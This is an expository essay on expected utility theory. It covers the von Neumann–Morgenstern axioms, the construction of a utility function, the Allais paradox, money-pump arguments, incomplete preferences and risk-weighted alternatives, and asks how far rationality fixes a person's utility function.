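# How far rationality axioms, ethics and agreed goals determine a utility function

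## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Expected utility theory is the view that an agent who does not know which outcome an act will bring should choose the act with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome's number by its probability. It has been the standard account of rational choice under risk since the mid-twentieth century. But it does not settle where the numbers come from, or whether one assignment can be right and another wrong. Some economists and philosophers hold that an agent's numbers need only be consistent. Others think the choice is narrowed further, perhaps to a single function, by additional formal conditions, the reasonableness of the preferences themselves, impartial morality, or a goal that everyone concerned has agreed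 on.

The debate starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern first set out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet a short list of conditions, each outcome has a number, called its VNM utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

### Why a ranking is not enough

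An outcome is a possible final result, described in as much detail as the decision needs. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. A guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has probability one.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why expected utility theory needs more than a ranking of outcomes. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered. Leaving it means a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of being dry with free hands. Suppose the utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and encumbered, and 0 for wet. Then leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it has 5, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is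 the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The theory therefore gives definite advice only if the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

In the early twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that the sizes of the gaps between utilities could mean anything. As Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they argued that someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals only an order of preference. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

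Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied by asking about gambles as well, an approach the philosopher Frank Ramsey had anticipated in 1926. If the same person prefers a cup of coffee to a glass that will hold tea or milk depending on the toss of a fair coin, that is a reason to think that the step from milk up to coffee is larger than the step from coffee up to tea. The person only has to choose, without introspecting about how strong a preference is, and varying the odds makes the comparison as precise as one likes.

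### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, A ≻ B that the agent strictly prefers A, and A ~ B that the agent is indifferent. The mixture pA + (1−p)B, which yields A with probability p and B otherwise, is also a lottery. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with two lotteries over the same three prizes, one with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Playing the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 is equivalent to a single lottery with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The theorem assumes that the agent treats the two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent as the same. Some textbooks list this assumption as a fifth axiom, called "reduction of compound lotteries".

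*Completeness* is the condition that the agent can compare any two lotteries: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A patient choosing between surgery and medication must prefer one of them or find them equally good. This is a strong demand when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it might be more realistic to allow for gaps in a person's preferences, and remarked that the resulting theory would describe utility by several numbers instead of one.

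*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, must like tea at least as much as milk. The usual defence is the "money pump" argument. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If the agent starts with A, it is willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then to pay a little to get A back. After three trades that each looked acceptable, the agent has A again but less money.

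*Continuity* requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it decides the choice. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. For example, let A be gaining $10, B the status quo, and C death. Many people who say they would never risk their life for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of being killed.

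Stating continuity with strict preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C, avoids a conflict with independence. Li, who formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, words the condition so that it also covers cases where B ties with A. Under that wording, some gamble between A and C would have to be better than A itself, which contradicts independence, so an agent with any strict preference would break at least one axiom.

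*Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, preserves the preference between them. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for any C and any p above zero, and the same goes for indifference. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. The rationale is that the two gambles differ only if the coin doesn't land on water, and in that case the agent gets either tea or coffee. It doesn't matter whether tea and water go well together, because the agent never gets both.

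Critics of expected utility theory mostly target this axiom, and their best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a ticket drawn from a hundred decides the prize. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves a choice between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. Yet within each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, and without them the two choices are identical. No utility function on the money prizes fits both preferences, but many people who understand this still don't consider them irrational.

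The independence axiom, on which most of the argument depends, is not stated in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) explains why. The book's axioms apply to "utilities", which are best understood as classes of lotteries that the agent finds equally good, and the book mixes these classes as though they were single lotteries. That makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is, which is a form of independence. The mathematics was correct, but readers could not see that they were accepting this assumption. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash each published the condition explicitly in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952.

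### Building the utility function

The proof is constructive. Given a finite set of outcomes and an agent who is not indifferent between all of them, it provides a method for finding a utility for each outcome.

1. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order. Give the worst outcome, W, utility 0 and the best, B, utility 1.
2. Take an outcome M somewhere in between. Offer the agent a choice between M for certain and a gamble with probability p of B and 1−p of W. Start with a fair coin. If the agent prefers M, raise p; if the agent prefers the gamble, lower it. Given the other axioms, continuity ensures that some p leaves the agent indifferent, and independence ensures that there is only one, because a larger chance of the best outcome is always better.
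3. Make that p the utility of M.
4. To evaluate any other lottery, replace each outcome in it with the gamble on B and W that the agent finds equally good. By independence the replacement makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Collapse the result into a single gamble on B and W. Its probability of B is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where each pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ in the original lottery and u(xᵢ) is its utility. This sum is the lottery's expected utility.
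5. Any two lotteries, treated this way, differ only in their chance of B. The agent prefers the larger chance, and so prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function on outcomes satisfies all four axioms.

A patient with a disability could die, regain full health, or continue living with the disability. Death is the worst outcome and has utility 0, while full health is the best and has utility 1. The patient is indifferent between living with the disability and a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, so life with the disability has utility 0.8. A surgeon offers an operation with a 75% chance of a full cure and a 25% chance of death. The patient refuses because the operation's expected utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, which is less than 0.8.

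So far this mostly restates what the patient said, since someone who needs an 80% chance of a cure will turn down 75%. The theorem is more useful for gambles the patient has never considered. Suppose a second surgeon offers a gentler procedure, with a 50% chance of a cure, a 40% chance of no change and a 10% chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.82, which is higher than the 0.8 for staying disabled, so the patient should accept. The reasoning follows the fourth step above. The patient is indifferent between a 40% chance of staying disabled and a 32% chance of a cure plus an 8% chance of death. After that substitution, the procedure amounts to an 82% chance of a cure and an 18% chance of death, and the patient would accept any chance of a cure above 80%.

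Expected utility theory usually works out what an agent should choose from what the agent wants. As Schwarz points out, the method here does the reverse and infers wants from choices. This isn't circular, because the method can fail. A patient who preferred living with the disability to every gamble between full health and death, however good the odds, would have no VNM utility function. To conclude from the theorem that a rational agent ought to maximise expected utility, we must also assume that rationality requires following the axioms and that the function the method finds is the agent's real utility function. Philosophers have disputed both assumptions, and part of the dispute is over whether VNM utility measures how good an outcome is.

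### What the numbers leave open

Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 was a convenience. If we multiply every utility by 50 and add 10, death has 10, disabled life 50 and full health 60. The operation now has an expected utility of 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5, which is still below 50, so the patient still refuses. Any positive affine transformation, u′ = au + b with a positive, preserves the order of lotteries in this way. It changes every lottery's expected utility from EU to a·EU + b, because the probabilities sum to one, and since a is positive, a lottery with a higher EU still has a higher value after the change.

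No other change preserves all of the patient's preferences between gambles. Once two outcomes have utilities, the patient's indifference between a middle outcome and a gamble on those two fixes the middle outcome's utility. For example, squaring the original utilities keeps death at 0 and full health at 1 but lowers disabled life to 0.64. The three outcomes keep their ranking, but a patient with those utilities would accept the operation. Economists describe this by saying that VNM utility is unique up to positive affine transformation.

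Utility scales are usually compared to temperature scales, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did themselves. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both their unit and their zero. Since 10 °C is 50 °F and 20 °C is 68 °F, the second temperature is "twice as hot" only in Celsius, so the ratio is not a fact about the weather. Ratios of intervals, however, are the same on both scales. On both of the patient's utility scales, the step from death to disabled life is four times the step from disabled life to full health (0.8 against 0.2, and 40 against 10). That ratio is a fact about the patient's preferences between gambles. But assigning 0 to death does not mean that death is neutral or lacks value in some absolute sense, and the method does not divide outcomes into good and bad ones. Nor is full health "25% better" than disabled life because 1 is 25% more than 0.8, since the same calculation on the second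 scale gives 20%.

Adding utilities across people fails for the same reason. Suppose a clinic can cure only one of two patients. A cure would raise Ana's utility from 0.8 to 1 and Ben's from 0.5 to 1, so the total is higher if the clinic cures Ben. But multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten represents her preferences just as well. Her gain is then 2, and the total is higher if the clinic cures Ana, although neither patient's preferences have changed. Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 would prevent this reversal, but it requires a further decision about how to weigh people, which their preferences don't determine. Two travellers can agree on every choice between holidays, including gambles, while one loves the top destination and the other finds it only the least bad. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that their argument concerned one person's utilities and implied nothing about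 comparisons between people.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern thought they had defined

After deriving expected utility from a few plausible-looking conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether they had shown too much, and whether their axioms had assumed the conclusion "in some oblique way". They replied that they had practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They said they had assumed only that people can rank imagined events and that such events can be combined with probabilities, not that one preference can be stronger than another.

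Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves raised the hardest case for this account, in which a person might enjoy or dread the act of taking a chance, apart from the prizes. They replied that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated without contradiction at their level of analysis, and that excluding it seemed legitimate unless economics acquired a much more refined psychology. This reply fairly describes what the theorem can and cannot express, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks the feeling is real and matters to the choice.

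The philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility as an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain (quoted in Broome 1991, *Utility*). VNM utility instead represents preferences, whatever they are for. A parent who would die to save a child gives a higher utility to the outcome in which the parent dies and the child lives, even if that outcome brings the parent no pleasure. Economists kept using the same word for both ideas, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, traces mistakes in the discipline to this.

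*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) uses "experienced utility" for how good or bad something feels and "decision utility" for the weight an outcome has in choice. Its example is a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have equal decision utility for him even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

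The gap also appears in people with ordinary memories. In a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors added about a minute of mild discomfort to the end of the procedure for a randomly chosen half. Those patients later rated the whole experience as less bad than the other patients did. The trial measured ratings rather than choices, but Kahneman and colleagues report that people who choose which of several episodes to repeat generally pick the one they remember most favourably. A utility function inferred from such choices would represent people's preferences quite accurately but would be a wrong measure of what they felt during the episodes.

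### Three senses of "arbitrary"

People often complain that utility numbers are arbitrary, and the complaint can mean at least three things, which call for different answers.

The charge of arbitrariness may be about scale, such as why death is assigned 0 rather than 10 or −500. These numbers are arbitrary, but this does no harm because any positive affine transformation of the utilities leaves the advice unchanged. The patient's refusal of the operation is not arbitrary, since the patient refuses on every such scale.

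Or it may be about spacing, such as why disabled life sits at 0.8 rather than 0.6 when death is at 0 and full health is at 1. The spacing is not a convention, because a patient at 0.6 accepts the surgeon's 75% chance of a cure and a patient at 0.8 refuses it. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, their answers to questions about gambles determine the spacing completely, but the axioms don't determine which answers to give. A patient who needs an 80% chance of a cure and one who needs only 60% are equally consistent, and if one of them is making a mistake, the theorem cannot identify which.

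The complaint may also be about how the outcomes are ranked. Someone who assigns a utility of 1 to death, 0.2 to disabled life and 0 to full health will seek out the deadliest operation available. Their preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, because every assignment of utilities to outcomes yields preferences that satisfy all four axioms.

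## First view: any consistent utility function is permissible

One long-standing view holds that no preference is irrational in itself and that only combinations of preferences can be. On this view, even the patient who consistently ranks death above full health is not irrational. Philosophers call the view Humean, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, but economists have relied on it most. According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, rationality in economics meant simply consistency in preferences throughout the twentieth century.

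### From Hume to Savage

Hume wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that it is not "contrary to reason" to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. He argued that a passion (his word for desires and emotions) can't be true or false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything. In this respect, being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. In both cases the fault is in the belief. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because they think it's delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it isn't.

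This argument also allows inconsistent preferences, so most modern Humeans, who require consistency, need some other support for it. If preferences represent nothing, it is unclear how two of them could contradict each other, and a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A commits neither of the two faults Hume describes.

Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage compared the requirements of rational choice to logic. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, Ramsey abandoned his earlier psychological account of subjective probability and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gave axioms for choices made without given probabilities, and called the first of them "a logic-like criterion of consistency". Logic helps people find contradictions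 among their beliefs and work out what those beliefs imply, but it does not supply the beliefs. Savage wanted to use his axioms in the same way, to check his own decisions for consistency and to break complicated decisions into simple ones.

He admitted that he could not refute someone who made no logical mistakes but put personal taste above the axioms. He could only say that circular preferences made him uncomfortable, as contradictory beliefs did, and that when he compared the three preferences in such a circle, he found he no longer held at least one of them. He also doubted that any further principles would lead reasonable people with the same tastes and information to the same decision.

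The comparison with logic explains much of the view's appeal. A logician can tell people that their beliefs conflict without knowing which belief is false, and a decision theorist can likewise advise people whose values differ completely. The theory doesn't assume that people are selfish, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is a common misconception about it. But consistent beliefs can still be false, so the comparison alone cannot show that consistent preferences are never mistaken. A Humean also needs Hume's premise that there is nothing for a preference to be wrong about, and anyone who thinks some outcomes really are better than others will reject that premise.

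### Why the axioms exclude no utility function

Suppose there are n outcomes, x₁ to xₙ. Give each one any real number u(xᵢ), and let an agent rank lotteries by their expected utility, EU. The proof that this agent satisfies the axioms rests on one fact about mixtures:

EU(pA + (1−p)C) = p·EU(A) + (1−p)·EU(C).

This is true because each outcome's probability in the mixture is the same weighted average of its probabilities in A and C. The four axioms follow.

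- *Completeness.* Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If EU(A) ≥ EU(B) and EU(B) ≥ EU(C), then EU(A) ≥ EU(C).
- *Continuity.* If EU(A) > EU(B) > EU(C), let t = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)), which lies strictly between 0 and 1. A mixture of A and C is better than B when the chance of A is above t and worse when it is below t, so suitable values of p and q exist.
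- *Independence.* Mixing both A and B with C in the same proportions changes the difference between them from EU(A) − EU(B) to p·(EU(A) − EU(B)). Since p is positive, the sign stays the same.

The proof assumes nothing about what the outcomes are or which numbers they have, but it does need every lottery to have a finite expected utility, which a finite list of outcomes guarantees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of the St. Petersburg gamble in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is worth 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Even a tiny chance of playing is then better than any prize with finite utility, so continuity fails.

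When there are n outcomes, setting the worst at 0 and the best at 1 leaves n−2 utilities to fill in. The axioms allow each of these to be any number from 0 to 1, whatever the others are. With ten outcomes, for example, eight utilities are left open. The agent's tastes also decide which outcomes are best and worst.

For the patient with a disability, the only free number is u, the utility of living with it. The first surgeon's operation has an expected utility of 0.75, and the gentler procedure has 0.5 + 0.4u. As before, a patient with u = 0.8 refuses the operation but accepts the gentler procedure. For a patient with u = 0.6, the expected utilities are 0.75 for the operation, 0.74 for the gentler procedure and 0.6 for no treatment, so this patient prefers the operation to both alternatives. The operation is best when u is below 0.625, the gentler procedure when u is between 0.625 and about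 0.833, and no treatment when u is higher.

A doctor who thinks the patient at 0.6 undervalues life with a disability cannot call that patient inconsistent, because the proof applies to both patients. The doctor could still object, as Hume allows, by showing that the patient has a false belief about what such a life is like.

The preference in Hume's example can also be represented by a utility function. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 1 to nothing happening, 0.4 to the end of the world and 0 to a scratched finger. To be consistent, they must, for example, choose the certain end of the world over any gamble with more than a 60% chance of a scratched finger and otherwise no change. If they always choose the option with the higher expected utility, they satisfy all four axioms.

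### What the axioms do exclude

Every utility function satisfies the axioms, but some sets of preferences don't come from any utility function. The best-known example is the pair of choices people commonly make in Allais's problem.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
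| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The pattern is to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In the first choice, a 10% chance of a very large fortune does not seem worth a small risk of missing a large one. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal (10% and 11%), but the prize in Gamble 4 is five times bigger.

Write a, b and c for the utilities of $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000. The first preference requires

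b > 0.01a + 0.89b + 0.10c, and so 0.11b > 0.01a + 0.10c.

The second requires

0.90a + 0.10c > 0.89a + 0.11b, and so 0.01a + 0.10c > 0.11b.

These contradict each other, whatever the three numbers are.

Each preference is acceptable when paired with a different one. If a has a utility of 0 and c has a utility of 1, someone for whom $500,000 has a utility of 0.95 prefers Gambles 1 and 3, and someone for whom it has a utility of 0.85 prefers Gambles 2 and 4. The preferences switch at a utility of 10/11, or about 0.91. A person can consistently be cautious in both choices or bold in both, but not cautious in the first and bold in the second.

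*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how Savage broke one of his own axioms when Allais put the two choices to him over lunch at a Paris symposium in May 1952. Savage later set aside tickets 12 to 100, because his choice would not affect the prize in either situation if one of them was drawn, and asked himself what he wanted if one of the first eleven came up. In that case he would not exchange a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

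He said that he had corrected an error, although he also thought that in an important sense preferences "cannot be in error". He compared his case to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56, who is tempted to add a radio because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

Another person could have corrected the same error the other way, by deciding that the exchange was attractive and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The axioms require someone with inconsistent preferences to change at least one of them, but they don't determine which. Dietrich and colleagues use this point against economists who want policy to correct people's mistaken choices. If someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x, a policymaker who wants to help can't tell from the axioms which choice was the mistake.

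Savage's defence also depends on people agreeing with him after reflection. He accepted that anyone who still held both of Allais's preferences after careful thought would have to abandon or modify the axiom those preferences violate. Shafer (1986) argued in *Savage Revisited* that evidence of how people really choose cannot be dismissed, because Savage's case relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Zappia reports that Savage was willing, in private letters, to consider a more realistic set of axioms if his critics could produce one.

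### Money pumps and where they stop

Savage's discomfort with circular preferences will not persuade someone who doesn't feel it. The money pump argument is meant to give that person a reason to avoid such preferences, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains a flaw in its simplest form. Suppose a traveller prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. She has a ticket to Cardiff. A dealer offers to swap it for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Amsterdam, then Amsterdam for Cardiff, charging a penny each time. If she considers each offer on its own, she ends up with the ticket she started with and three pence less.

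But if she knows what offers are coming, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would mean ending up with Cardiff. She prefers Bangkok to Cardiff, so she will refuse the second swap. The first swap therefore gets her to Bangkok for a penny, which she thinks is a good deal, so she accepts it and stops there.

A different set of offers can make her lose money even with perfect foresight. Suppose she has a ticket to Amsterdam. The dealer plans to offer a free swap for Bangkok and, if she refuses, a free swap for Cardiff. Before he begins, she can pay him a penny to go away. She knows she would take Cardiff at the last step, so she would accept Bangkok to avoid ending up with Cardiff. If he begins, then, she will go to Bangkok. She would rather pay a penny and go to Amsterdam, so she pays him, even though she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing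 both swaps.

Losing the penny matters only because she ends up with an outcome she ranks below another she could have had. According to the same textbook, almost all violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can lead to choices of this kind.

The argument can show at most that preferences should be consistent. An agent with any complete and transitive ranking who reasons backwards through such offers picks the branch that leads to the better result at each choice, and so finishes with the best available outcome by that ranking. Even an agent who would rather see the world end than scratch a finger will never pay to avoid an offer they could refuse.

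Even against the traveller, the argument works only if she cannot decide at the start to refuse both swaps and then stick to that plan. If she could, she would save her penny, though at the last step she would have to act against her preference for Cardiff. A defender of her preferences may say that she should learn to stick to plans. The usual answer is that preferences a person must keep overriding are poor guides to choice.

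### Must a rational person be able to compare everything?

Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality governs only the judgments that a person actually makes. For example, someone choosing between a career in the army and a career as a priest may have no preference between them without being indifferent. An indifferent person would prefer the army if it paid slightly more, because the better-paid army career is preferable to the original one, which is as good as the priesthood. But this person may well still have no preference after the raise.

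Some economists defend completeness by defining preference as what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. Since the person must choose something, there are no gaps. This definition secures the axiom but ignores the person's judgment, which was the point in dispute. Others say that either one career is better for the person or the two are equal, and the person doesn't know which is true. Savage guessed that a theory allowing for gaps would lose much in power and gain little in realism, though he thought that only "an enthusiastic exploration" could settle the question.

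The economist Robert Aumann provided such a theory in 1962. If a person's preferences satisfy the other conditions but have gaps, at least one utility function gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility whenever the person has a strict preference. Usually many functions do this, and the whole set can represent the person. For example, suppose a patient can say only that life with a disability has a utility between 0.7 and 0.9. The gentler procedure then has an expected utility between 0.78 and 0.86, so it beats the first operation's 0.75 on every function in the set. Staying disabled is better than the gentler procedure on some functions and worse on others. This patient should refuse the first operation and may choose either of the other two options.

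Most decision theorists now follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in replacing completeness with a weaker requirement, that a person could fill any gaps in their preferences without breaking the other requirements. This does not reduce the Humean's freedom, because a person with gaps has several utility functions instead of one, and the axioms already allowed each of them.

### Must a rational person ignore risk as such?

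The challenge to independence begins with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between no cups and two. One drinker cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but wants a guaranteed minimum and would give up that guarantee only for a very large possible gain. Expected utility theory can account for either preference only by giving the second cup less utility than the first, which seems wrong for the drinker who would enjoy both cups equally.

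The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility, separates the two attitudes. List a gamble's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The gamble's value is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(P₃)·(u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome and counts its utility in full. The agent then weights each improvement on it by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement and the function r reflects the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain gains get less weight than their probability. For the second coffee drinker, with one unit of utility per cup, the coin toss is then worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, less than the 1 for a certain cup.

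The same r fits Allais's pattern. If $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, Gamble 1 is worth 0.5 and Gamble 2 about 0.495, while Gamble 3 is worth about 0.006 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.01. Buchak keeps most of Savage's axioms but weakens the one that rules out these preferences. Her agents can choose a risk function as well as a utility function, so her theory permits more than the orthodox one.

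Its most discussed difficulty concerns sequences of choices. Suppose the organisers of the lottery first reveal only whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, the agent receives $500,000. If it is, the agent may take $500,000 or accept a 10/11 chance of winning $2,500,000. Taking the sure money amounts to Gamble 1, and accepting the chance amounts to Gamble 2. Beforehand, the agent with r(p) = p² prefers Gamble 1. But if the ticket turns out to be among the first eleven, the chance is worth (10/11)², or about 0.83, and the agent will accept it. An agent who foresees this would pay a small fee in advance for a guaranteed $500,000, even though refusing the chance later would secure the same sum for free.

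This is the traveller's problem again, and a more serious objection than the claim that independence is obvious. But it assumes that a rational agent deciding what to do next ignores risks that have already passed. Someone who cares about the risk in a whole plan may not accept that. Defenders of such theories either deny that their agents must choose this way or consider the result tolerable.

Another orthodox reply is to keep independence and describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 may bring regret that winning nothing in the second situation does not. If "$0 with regret" is a separate outcome, Allais's preferences fit a utility function. Savage allowed such redescription. For example, a pilot who apparently risks his life on a stunt for nothing may need to prove his courage to his colleagues. But with enough redescription, any choice can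 satisfy the axioms, and Savage thought no fixed rule could determine when the practice had gone too far. Broome concludes that the Humean view is unstable for this reason. Fairness raises a similar problem for independence.

### Summary of preferences or strength of desire

The debate over risk also depends on what utility is. Some theorists, including many economists, treat it as a summary of preferences. On this view, the patient's 0.8 only describes which gambles the patient would accept. It cannot explain why the patient refuses the operation, because that refusal is one of the choices it describes. Others, including Allais, think utility measures something psychologically real, such as how strongly the patient wants each outcome, and that choices are only evidence of it.

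Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* shows that transitivity and independence follow from the claim that rational preferences maximise expected utility. Completeness does not follow from that claim, though the theorem requires it. A person with incomplete preferences has no single utility function if utility only summarises preferences, but may have one if utility is a strength of desire, even if their preferences don't fully reveal it. Wedgwood rejects the Humean view and argues that rational choices maximise expected goodness.

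A Humean can accept either reading, since a desire may have a definite strength without that strength being correct or incorrect. But the second reading makes expected utility theory harder to defend. A miser may value every dollar equally and still dislike gambling. If utility summarises his preferences, a function that gives each extra dollar less utility than the last may describe his choices accurately. If utility is the strength of his desires, that function misdescribes him. A defender of expected utility must then explain why the miser should choose by the probability-weighted average of those strengths rather than by a rule like Buchak's.

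## Second view: further formal conditions determine the shape of the function

The second view lies between accepting every consistent utility function and insisting on a particular goal. It adds conditions to the four axioms that constrain how preferences between gambles carry over when the prizes change in some regular way, without specifying what a person should want. Some of these conditions determine the function's shape except for a single number, and one pair determines it completely. How far they determine a rational person's utility function depends on whether rationality requires accepting them.

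### Adding the same sum to every prize

Suppose that the outcomes are amounts of money, that more is always better, and that adding the same sum to every prize never changes a preference. Someone who prefers a sure $40 to a coin toss between nothing and $100 must then prefer a sure $1,040 to a coin toss between $1,000 and $1,100.

Let u be this person's VNM utility function, and let c be the sum added. By the condition, the function u(x+c) ranks lotteries in exactly the same way as u(x). Since VNM utility is unique up to positive affine transformation, the two functions can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant:

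u(x+c) = a(c)·u(x) + b(c).

The numbers a(c) and b(c) may depend on the sum added, but not on x. Now go up the money scale in steps of c. Writing the equation for x+c and subtracting the equation for x gives

u(x+2c) − u(x+c) = a(c)·(u(x+c) − u(x)).

Each step therefore adds a(c) times as much utility as the step below it. If a(c) is 1, all steps add the same amount and u is a straight line. If a(c) is less than 1, the steps shrink at a constant rate, and if it is more than 1, they grow at a constant rate. This must hold for steps of every size, so the only candidates (up to positive affine transformation) are x, −e^(−kx) and e^(kx), with k > 0. Someone with utility x is risk-neutral, someone with −e^(−kx) is risk-averse, and someone with e^(kx) is risk-seeking. Economists say that all three have constant absolute risk aversion.

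If a person has constant absolute risk aversion, their answer about one gamble determines the whole function. The economist Matthew Rabin cites an example from Bengt Hansson (1988), in which such a person is indifferent between $7 for certain and a coin toss between nothing and $21. Their utility function can be written as u(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), so $0 has a utility of 0. With y = e^(−7k), the indifference requires 1 − y = ½(1 − y³), which simplifies to y² + y = 1, so y is about 0.618 and the utility of $7 is about 0.382. No prize has a utility as high as 1 on this scale, so a 38% chance of any prize has an expected utility below 0.38, and the person prefers the $7 however large the prize is.

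Few people would accept that, and the natural response is to doubt the condition. A student who won't risk the rent money on a coin toss may take the same bet after inheriting a million dollars. These choices are consistent because the prizes, described as total wealth, are different in the two cases. The condition describes people whose attitude to risk doesn't change as they get richer, and there may be few of them.

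### Multiplying every prize by the same factor

Similarly, suppose that prizes are positive amounts of total wealth and that multiplying every prize by the same positive factor never changes a preference. If we write each amount x as e^y, multiplying x by a factor adds a constant to y, so the previous result applies to y. Utility is then either linear in y, which makes it log x, or exponential in y, which makes it a power function, x^k or −x^(−k).

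Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent between keeping their wealth and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it, whether they have $1,000 or $1 billion. Someone with the utility function −1/x is more cautious, and is indifferent to a gamble with an even chance of doubling their wealth or losing a third of it. A separate argument for the logarithm is based on long-run growth, and governments use power functions in public policy.

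The proportional condition concerns a person who actually has, say, a hundred times as much money, and that person may have different needs. The condition therefore doesn't follow from the principle that a sensible preference shouldn't depend on whether we count money in dollars or cents. Counting in cents only relabels the prizes, and any utility function can be rewritten for the new unit.

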